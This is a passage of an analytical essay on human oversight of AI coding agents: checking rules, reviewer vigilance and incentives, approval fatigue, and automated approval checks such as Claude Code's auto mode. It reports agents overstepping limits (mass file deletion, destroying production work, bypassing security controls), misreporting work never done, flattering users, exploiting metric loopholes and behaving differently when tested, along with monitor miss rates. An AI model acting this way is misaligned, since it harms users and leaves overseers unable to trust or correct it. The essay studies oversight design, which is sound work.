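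Agents that run on the same model are likely to make the same errors, and using different models only partly helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do this more often. On the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91%. A second AI reviewer may therefore raise d less than its accuracy suggests, and Catalini and colleagues warn that such checks create false confidence.

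Errors also cluster over time. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a script in the wrong place and later reported that a login step was missing when it was there. In two sets of agent records, taking earlier errors into account improved predictions of later ones. One test covered only 52 errors in 78 sessions, and the labels were provisional. Still, a supervisor who finds one error should probably raise p for the rest of that session instead of keeping it at 2%.

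An error can also spread when other agents build on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple formula for the cost per action:

cost = c·(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + β·a)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread. If errors don't spread, β is zero, and the policy that minimizes review costs plus harm is to review everything when h is greater than c and nothing otherwise. If h is 30% of c and β is 1.5, the best policy by the same measure is to review about 22% of actions. So when errors spread, it can be worth checking work that seems too minor to review. The formula is conceptual, isn't based on data, and assumes that reviewers catch every error.

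### Rare and irreversible losses

The rule also assumes that L is known. Suppose one of the fifty $500 tasks, which nobody reads, could actually lose $500,000 because it changes a file that the whole company relies on. Accepted risk would then be about $14,700 instead of $4,700.

The chance of a rare error is just as hard to know. If reviewers check a thousand tasks perfectly and find no serious error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a task that could lose $5 million has an expected loss of $15,000. A thousand clean reviews are far too few to justify leaving such a task unreviewed, though they would be enough for tasks that could lose only $500.

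Some losses happen before anyone can review the work. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Anyone checking afterwards would have found the error too late to prevent it. In the rule, d should therefore be the chance of catching an error in time. When an action can't be undone, a person has to approve it beforehand, or the agent must lack the permissions to carry it out. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server deleted months of work.

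An average is also a poor guide to losses that a firm couldn't survive. A 1% chance of losing $1 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $10,000, but a firm with $500,000 in reserve should treat them differently. It could set a maximum loss and apply the rule only to tasks that couldn't exceed it. L should also include losses to outsiders, which a firm may have little reason to count.

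### Formal and real authority

Economists studied overloaded supervisors long before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who has no time to learn about a proposal usually does best to approve it, since a choice made in ignorance could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior can still overrule the decision.

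In their model, the superior learns what each possible project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed superior picks the best project, worth B. Otherwise, an informed subordinate proposes a favourite project, which is worth a fraction k of B to the superior on average. A superior with m similar subordinates chooses the E at which

(1 − k·e)·B = g′(m·E)

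The left-hand side is what the superior gains by being informed. The right-hand side is what the superior loses by giving a little more attention, a loss that rises with the total attention all the subordinates take.

Suppose B is 100, k is 0.8, e is 0.9, and each extra unit of attention costs 40 times the total already in use. With one subordinate, the superior is informed 70% of the time, and the subordinate's own choice prevails in 27% of cases. With five, the superior is informed about each one only 14% of the time, and the subordinates' choices prevail in 77% of cases. Each subordinate's work is then worth 76 instead of 92, but the five together produce 380 for the same total attention, so the superior gains from having more subordinates despite losing control.

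Much of this carries over to AI agents. Danjou had formal authority over the sales emails but approved some of them without reading them properly. Aghion and Tirole also show that superiors investigate less when a decision is urgent, and an agent that sits idle while awaiting approval can create that urgency. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that advise managers. A system that chooses the options and describes the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off.

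However, approving an unread proposal makes sense only if the proposal is worth something on average. Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project is never bad for the superior, but an agent's work can be. If a task is worth $200 and has a 2% chance of losing $50,000, the expected loss of $1,000 exceeds the task's value, so an overloaded supervisor should reject it unread.

The largest difference between a human subordinate and an AI agent concerns initiative. A human subordinate investigates more when the superior interferes less, because getting a favourite project approved brings benefits such as a better career. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run firm is always somewhat overloaded, because subordinates take more initiative when their superior lacks the time to interfere. That argument doesn't apply to an AI agent whose developers and users decide how hard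 it works. An overloaded supervisor loses control of the agent without getting more effort from it. The incentive problem may instead affect human employees, since research discussed in *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) suggests that delegating decisions to AI gives them less reason to exercise their own judgment.

An agent's aims can still differ from its supervisor's. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, argues that most current agents have no hidden agenda, but that an agent may pursue a badly specified goal or exploit a loophole in how people measure success. It also cites experiments in which models detected that they were being tested, so the work people check could be a poor guide to what an agent does when nobody is checking.

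### Choosing what to delegate

Aghion and Tirole suggest that superiors should delegate decisions that matter little to them or that they trust the subordinate to make. They also note that ordinary measures of profit leave out the superior's attention, so work that needs more of it should earn a higher return. The λ in the checking rule represents the value of that attention.

Tomašev and colleagues propose criteria for delegating to AI, three of which correspond closely to terms in the rule. Criticality is how important a task is and how serious a failure would be, so it mostly determines L. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result, which affects both t and d. Reversibility is how far people can undo the effects. It lowers L and determines whether they can safely leave the review until after the agent has acted.

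An agent could draft emails freely but ask before sending them, because a sent email is hard to reverse. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine work that is reversible and not critical. Critical work would need permissions limited to the task at hand and, where appropriate, a person's approval. When a task fails, the system can give it to another agent if it is reversible, but should stop or call a person if it is irreversible and critical.

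Under Aghion and Tirole's "contingent delegation," a subordinate can start a project without approval, and the superior can stop it later at some cost. If reversing an agent's work costs $1,000, the supervisor should leave a $300 mistake alone and reverse a $5,000 one. The arrangement saves attention only if someone notices the larger mistakes in time to reverse them.

The checking rule determines which tasks to review first, not whether to delegate them. In the example, review reduces the expected loss on each of the largest tasks from $1,000 to $300, and the rule puts these tasks first. But if each is worth only $200, the firm loses money on them even with review and would do better not to give them to an agent. A $5,000 task has an expected loss of $100 without review, so a firm could reasonably delegate it even if nobody has time to check it.

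When work is too hard to verify, Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing it into smaller parts until each part can be checked. This reduces L and makes errors easier to find, but it also adds checks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues found that a single check at the end of several steps can save human time. Dividing the work therefore makes most sense when automated tests can check the parts. If people have to check them, the extra hours are worthwhile only when an error in an early step would be serious and hard to see in the final result. Tomašev and colleagues have not tested their framework, so it offers reasons to prefer one arrangement over another but no measure of how much attention any of them would save.

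## Why checking becomes less careful

The checking rule assumes that a review has a fixed chance of catching a serious error, 70% in the examples. Psychologists who study people monitoring machines have found that this chance falls when people keep watch for a long time, when errors are rare, and when people who trust a system have other work to do. These three causes need different remedies.

### Long watches

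During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could keep watch before they began to miss things. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948) reports an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice as far as usual, and the watcher had to press a key. Most of the decline over the two-hour watch came early, with people missing about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, then 26%, 27% and 28% in the next three.

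Developers rarely supervise coding agents this way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. Most never followed an agent's reasoning as it worked, preferring to set limits and agree a plan beforehand, give the agent small tasks, and review the result. Mackworth's finding probably applies more to someone who watches an agent operate a live system. A long session of reviews could also make checking less careful, but there is little evidence for this. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) mentions a study in which engineers became less engaged as a task went on, but the study had only four participants.

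### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up each search sooner when tools were rare.

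This partly offsets the benefit of better agents. If the same percentages applied to agents' work, reviewers would miss 16 errors among 1,000 tasks with a 10% error rate, and three at a 1% error rate. Errors would fall tenfold, but missed errors only about fivefold. The firm is still better off, although by less than if reviewers always caught 70% of errors. Searching a picture takes seconds and reviewing code can take an hour, so the real percentages may be quite different.

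### Trust and competing work

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on people who check a trusted system too little. In a central experiment from 1993, participants in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults it missed, while those whose system switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught about 82%.

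When participants only had to monitor the engine, they caught nearly all the faults the automation missed in both conditions. The failures therefore came from the combination of steady automation and competing work. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that experts are affected too, and that simple practice doesn't overcome the problem. Someone running six agents is in much the same position as the participants who also had to steer, because checking one agent takes time from the others.

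### Loss of practice

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how operators who only monitor a process gradually fall out of practice at running it, but are expected to take over when the automation fails, which is when the job is hardest. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training because people so rarely have to step in.

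One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted to make a change as small as a font size in code that an agent had written, and spent quite a while working out how the code worked. The developer had lost familiarity with that one program, but may still program as well as before. Interviews can't settle whether months of supervising agents erode programming skill itself.

### The incentive to check

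Even an alert and skilled reviewer may have little reason to make the effort. Suppose a careful review costs the reviewer c in time and effort, the AI makes an error with probability p, and a careful review catches it with probability d. If the firm pays a reward R for each error caught, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

R·p·d ≥ c, or R ≥ c / (p·d)

With c = $20 and d = 0.7, the reward must be at least $571 when the AI makes errors in 5% of tasks, and $28,571 when it makes them in 0.1%. But the reviewer collects the larger reward much less often, so expected pay is $20 per task in both cases. This condition alone therefore doesn't make a reliable system more expensive to oversee.

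The expense comes from three further assumptions. The firm can't see how hard the reviewer works, can't pay less than zero, and bases pay on whether the final output is correct, regardless of who made it correct. The minimum reward is the same as before, but the reviewer now receives it for every correct output, including those that the AI got right by itself. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call the result the human-AI contracting paradox, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version.

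| AI error rate | Minimum reward | Expected pay per task, rewarding catches | Expected pay per task, rewarding correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $571 | $20 | $563 |
| 0.1% | $28,571 | $20 | $28,563 |

At the lower error rate, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time, and careful checking raises that to 99.97%. The firm has to pay a very large sum for every correct result to make that difference of 0.07 percentage points worth $20 to the reviewer.

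Dropping any one of these assumptions removes the expense. If the firm could observe effort, it would pay $20 for it. If it could fine reviewers, it could pay them $28.57 per task and take back $28,571 for each error they missed, which also averages $20 per task, but few people would accept such a job. If it compared the AI's draft with the final version, it could pay for corrections. At a 0.1% error rate, though, a reviewer doing 50 reviews a week would earn a reward only about once every 29 weeks and would probably want extra pay for the risk. The reviewer would also be tempted to report errors that weren't there.

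How fast the cost grows depends on how the reviewer is paid. Yin and colleagues show that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, and the reviewer doesn't mind risk, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. That is a 50-fold increase between the two error rates in the table. For more elaborate accuracy-based schemes, such as a bonus for a long run without errors, they prove only that expected pay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, which is about a 2.3-fold increase. Such a scheme might cost much less, but its cost would still rise without limit as errors became rarer.

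The model suits people paid by the task to label data better than it suits salaried engineers, who also care about their reputations and colleagues. In *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* (2026), the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative argues that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The Initiative infers this from the theory and gives no measurements of reviewers at work. It expects firms to respond by adopting AI more slowly, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

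The article's most useful suggestion is to choose AI that fails predictably. If the overall error rate were 0.1% and all the errors fell in a recognisable tenth of the tasks, the error rate in that tenth would be 1%. The minimum reward would fall to $2,857, and nobody would need to review the other nine-tenths.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy automated the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. This policy depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its errors, which is not always true.

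### What people miss when they supervise agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, directly tested how people supervise a coding agent. Thirty-six people each used the agent for six Python tasks. In two tasks its code was correct, in two it had a fault that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a hidden fault that they missed. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

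Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. If the reviewers in the earlier 100-task example caught errors at that rate instead of 70%, accepted risk would rise from $4,700 to about $9,000. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a fault, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although part of that difference must be time spent on the repair.

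None of the three psychological mechanisms explains these misses well, because the tasks were short, a third of them contained a hidden fault, and participants handled one agent at a time. More likely, many participants took a passed check as proof that the code was right. Dhanorkar and colleagues report that developers at work do this too, and that some assume an agent followed its plan because the plan looked sensible. In real work, people might catch an even smaller share of hidden faults, because the faults are rarer and other agents are waiting, or a larger share, because they have more to lose.

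Skill in Python helped participants find faults, but experience with agents didn't. Python beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern supports Bainbridge's view that a supervisor needs to know the underlying job.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though the second figure comes from just six people. Overall, they did no better on hidden faults that came after a visible failure than on those that came before.

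Outside the laboratory, people may not know what they have missed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents depart from what users expect, such as exceeding the task or reporting work they never did. Seventy-three experienced users then each rated five of these kinds for severity and noticeability. They tended to rate the more severe kinds as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Bypassing a security control, for example, scored high on severity and low on noticeability. These ratings are the impressions of 14 to 17 people per kind, and users may have judged some failures severe because they would be hard to spot.

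Users' reports are also a poor guide to error rates. In the study, users reported more experience of the kinds of failure that were easier to notice, so the hidden kinds are probably more common than they appear. Memory also distorts these reports. Thirteen of 16 users said they had met an agent that flattered them too much, but nobody mentioned it when first asked to recall a failure.

### Whether agents push people out of the loop

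*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. Users have to do their own jobs while approving actions that arrive faster than anyone could properly assess them. They begin to approve out of habit, lose track of what the agent is doing, and get less practice at the work itself. When the agent makes a serious mistake, they are poorly prepared to notice or correct it.

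Mitchell and colleagues add that less careful checking could also affect the agents, because developers often use approvals as a sign of success when they train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries over agents that report uncertainty. The worry is reasonable, but they present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened. Much of their evidence on lost skills comes from other kinds of automation, from chatbots, or from users' own accounts.

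They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. That difference makes adapting harder but doesn't rule it out. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they began the next three. They fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second. Ordinary practice may explain some of the gain, since the experiment had no comparison group without feedback.

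### Less careful or more selective

Checking less can still be careful, because an experienced user may have learned which tasks need attention. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, while another let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely people oversee agents depends on the task and the situation. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers left routine checks to other agents and kept for themselves the points that needed human judgement. Anthropic's data on Claude Code also fit this account, since experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often.

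Selective watching works when people can tell in advance which tasks matter. They usually know that a payment system matters more than a prototype. But an agent's faulty output doesn't always look wrong, as the hidden faults showed. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjustable oversight, surveyed 21 experienced users. Of these, 11 preferred to check in at key milestones, but 13 worried about subtle bugs that would pass review.

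Most available data, including merge rates for agents' code, can't show whether people are choosing what to check or becoming less careful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review time grows with the complexity of the work and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Those measures are better, but a person can spend a long time on a review and still miss a fault.

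The clearest test would be to plant known errors in both important and unimportant work, and follow the same reviewers over several months. Suppose a firm plants 100 errors in each kind of work, and reviewers at first catch 70 in each. These invented figures show two ways that detection could change:

| | Caught in important work | Caught in unimportant work | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 70 | 140 |
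| Later, if more selective | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Later, if less careful | 45 | 45 | 90 |

The total falls by the same amount in both cases, so a firm that recorded only the total could not tell which had happened. It would also need to record review time, because reviewers who caught fewer errors in the same time would be getting worse at checking, whatever they chose to check.

### Remedies that have been tested

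Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept detecting signals about as well as at the start. A supervisor could do other work between shifts, so the firm wouldn't have to lose that time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation and shifts for people who oversee agents, but they don't test these measures. If reviewers miss faults because they trust a passed check, rest won't help much.

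The evidence for planting errors is stronger when the problem is that targets are rare. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets became rare, people could still recognise them but became less willing to report one. Several attempts to correct this failed, but interrupting the search with short periods of frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. People's detection then held up when targets became rare again.

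To restore the incentive to check, Yin and colleagues propose that the firm deliberately make the AI's answer wrong in a small share of tasks and pay the reviewer a bonus for each planted error they correct. If the firm does this in 5% of tasks, with c and d as before, a bonus of $571 is enough to make checking worthwhile, however rarely the AI makes errors of its own. The bonuses cost about $20 per task on average. In simulations on survey and protein data, this kind of scheme, combined with a better choice of tasks to label, reached the same statistical precision for about 70–80% less money. The simulated reviewers behaved exactly as the theory assumes, but real ones might learn to recognise planted errors, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing genuine mistakes that people have already corrected. With agents, the firm must also make sure that a planted error never takes effect.

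The best-tested remedy for complacency is to give the work back to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants in a flight simulator take over the automated task for ten minutes mid-session, after which the participants were better at catching the automation's failures. For a developer, the equivalent might be writing some code by hand each week, which would also provide the practice that Bainbridge thought operators lacked.

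Better summaries have produced the least improvement so far. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve people judged whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct, using this interface for some answers and the ordinary record of the agent's steps for others. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new interface, and 271 with the ordinary record. But they made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface, compared with 35 with the ordinary record, a difference too small to mean much.

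The new interface also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong. Such summaries shorten reviews, but supervisors may miss just as many errors and be more confident that there are none.

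## How approval passes from people to settings and automated checks

Breaks, planted errors and periods of manual work are ways to keep people careful. The companies that make coding agents have mostly chosen instead to ask people for fewer approvals. Many of their users were already reviewing less. They read each request at first, then approved requests by habit, then changed a setting to stop the requests, and now step in only when something looks wrong.

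### From prompts to settings

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which says "approval fatigue" leads people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a figure of 97%.

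Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are evidently willing to refuse when a question seems worth reading.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence of habit. Partway through a coding session, the research firm running the study replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the older research on long watches and rare errors. The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than developers working with their own files, so developers may do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its own product.

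Users who tire of approval requests can switch them off. In June 2026, almost half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had also approved a whole family of commands in advance. Someone writes such a rule once, probably out of irritation, and it then approves every later command it covers, including the rare one that should have been refused.

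### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones, where a turn is the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops. A user who approves every action seldom needs to interrupt, because the agent already stops for each approval. Anthropic therefore thinks experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching for trouble.

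That is plausible, but the figures would look much the same if experienced users gave the agent harder jobs that needed more correction. People who dislike working with agents may also quit long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the data. Interruptions reflect only the problems that someone noticed.

Users seem to keep control of the plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified the decisions made in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, ranging from five for novices at the task to 12 for experts. These users spend their attention on specifying tasks, the time counted as s in the capacity formula, and very little on approving the steps.

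Data on companies that build their own agents with Claude are less reassuring. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex ones. Under the checking rule, complex work would usually get more human involvement, since more tends to be able to go wrong. But a task with hundreds of steps is also the hardest to approve step by step. Both percentages are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

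### Deployment overhang

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between how much autonomy models can handle and how much they exercise in practice. Its main evidence is that the longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in length over three months, to more than 45 minutes. Their length didn't jump with each new model, which may have been because the increase came from users gaining trust. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds over the same period, so in most turns users still left the agent alone only briefly.

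A limit on the model's ability could produce the same smooth curve. People switch to a new model over several weeks, and the published curve is a seven-day average, so a sudden jump would look gradual. The software around the model also improves between releases. From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter again while the number of users doubled, so a change in who uses the product can also affect turn length.

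The company's other evidence is open to similar doubts. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That could as easily mean that the agent's ability had been the limit and was improving. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, far longer than a typical turn. But an agent may need much less time than a person for the same task, and the estimate is for a 50% success rate, which gives a user good reason to supervise the agent closely.

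Newer figures show longer runs but are inconclusive. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses 2026 data from customers of a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams. It reports that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code runs lasted at least 94 minutes, while the median run lasted one minute. The longest turns rose above 150 minutes when Claude Opus 4.7 came out, a jump of the kind missing from the earlier data, but soon settled near 90 minutes, within the previous model's range of 70–100. Some of these agents were also just waiting, including one that waited over three hours for an automated build to finish.

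An automated check has replaced most approval requests, and with it Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). So approval requests, more than ability, had been cutting those runs short. Output rose far less. Users at business customers that adopted the check complete about 25% more pull requests, and even that may overstate the effect, because those customers chose to adopt it. By Amdahl's law, a team would get the same gain by eliminating a step that took a fifth of its time. Longer uninterrupted runs are therefore a poor measure of how much approvals had limited output.

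AI companies have an interest in the idea of an overhang, because it implies that customers already have more capability than they use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI make similar arguments.

### How auto mode decides

The automated check in Claude Code is called auto mode. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo later, go ahead without this check. A separate AI model compares most other actions with what the user asked for. It blocks actions that would destroy data, send data outside, weaken security or affect other people's systems, unless the user clearly authorised them. For example, a request to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code) doesn't authorise the agent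 to delete the copies that colleagues share.

The check has two steps. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower step then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The agent receives the reason for a block and usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person. Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the feature:

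| | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked among 10,000 ordinary actions by staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed among 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed among 1,000 simulated data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step nearly eliminates false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The fast filter alone would catch about nine of them and block about 850 harmless actions, while both steps together would catch about eight and block about 40 harmless ones. Using the filter alone would therefore catch one more dangerous action but raise about 810 more false alarms. At a minute each, a person would need about 13.5 hours to review them. At $60 an hour, that would cost about $810, which would be worthwhile if the dangerous action could lose $5,000. But the reviewer would have to read the 800th alarm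 as carefully as the first, and the experiment with paid testers suggests that few people would.

The 17% is the most important figure in the table and the least certain, because it rests on only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers stopped only six of the 116 that it let through. Adding manual approval of every action would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. This comparison applies to people who approve by habit. Anthropic concedes that for someone who reads every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

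Real sessions showed a similar pattern to the experiment, though they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose which mode to work in, and they may prefer manual approval for riskier jobs.

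Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who goes back to approving each action when an agent is changing live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both reserve their attention for actions that could cause large or irreversible losses, consistent with the checking rule.

Other companies have built similar checks. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, *Auto-review*, calls its version "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The check caught 90.3% of simulated cases in which an agent went too far, though Trębacz and colleagues warn that it guarantees nothing. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the code editor Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption. Independent tests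 of such systems are less favorable. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), agents with approvers that judged only the text of a request still caused harm in 14.8–18.8% of test tasks, compared with 19.7% with no approver.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and Cursor's check is also the default for new users. A new user can therefore start with most approvals already handed to automated checks, without having spent years approving requests by hand and learning which ones to refuse.

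All these systems check whether an action is dangerous, but an agent can build entirely the wrong thing without doing anything dangerous. In the capacity formula, they remove approvals from q but leave the review time r unchanged, so the supervisor who reviews everything still can't handle more than 23 tasks a week unless something replaces reading the result.

### Five substitutes for attention

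| Substitute | Human time it saves | What it can't judge | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted environment | Approving actions that stay inside it | Whether the work done inside is right | Whoever gives the agent access to new tools |
| Reversible actions | Approving actions beforehand | Whether anything needs undoing | Whoever keeps the backups and version history |
| Tests | Rereading work to see whether it still functions | Behaviour that no test covers | The project's developers |
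| Formal proofs | Checking case after case | Whether the specification describes what people want | Whoever writes the specification |
| AI reviewers | The first reading of the work | Requirements nobody wrote down, and faults the model can't see | The vendor, plus whoever writes the firm's rules |

A restricted environment, or sandbox, saves the most approvals by limiting the files and networks an agent can reach. In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Without an automated reviewer, a person would have had to review the other 720, which would take 12 hours at a minute each. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way by itself in four of the rejected cases, leaving three for a person. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and an agent that can reach nothing outside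 it can't do much of the work people want.

If an action can be undone, a person can review it afterwards instead of approving it beforehand. Later review could cover most of what agents do. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. But that is still about 8,000 actions, and somebody has to notice when a reversible action needs undoing.

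A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Repeating it takes almost no effort, but it can miss faults. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), 39 coding agents made 14,446 changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests, but a stronger set of tests rejected 18.6% of them. Some of the stronger tests may have checked for things the task didn't require, so the true share of faulty changes is probably lower.

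A formal proof shows that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. A computer checks the proof, so a person can read the specification instead of the program. This saves a lot of reading when the specification is much shorter than the code. But if the specification leaves out a requirement, the program can meet it and still do the wrong thing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that without a specification from outside, an AI reviewer can only check the code "against itself, not against intent".

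People have to write the rules that automated checks apply and revise them as the work changes. This upkeep is easy to overlook because it happens outside the task. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested how well AI models recognise risky actions, using 2,643 synthetic examples and 28 rules. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules improved detection in all 23 models that could be tested and reduced false alarms in 21. For one model, unnecessary interruptions fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of harmless actions. Beno works for Agent Approve, a company with a stake in the result, but it is unsurprising that clearer rules work better. Cursor's team labelled 6,122 examples to test its automated check and had to redo labels whenever it changed the policy.

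Writing the rules that replace human approval also takes people's time. A vendor can spread that work over all its customers, but a firm that writes its own rules for a few agents may spend more hours on them than it saves.

### How tests replaced reading in the Bun port

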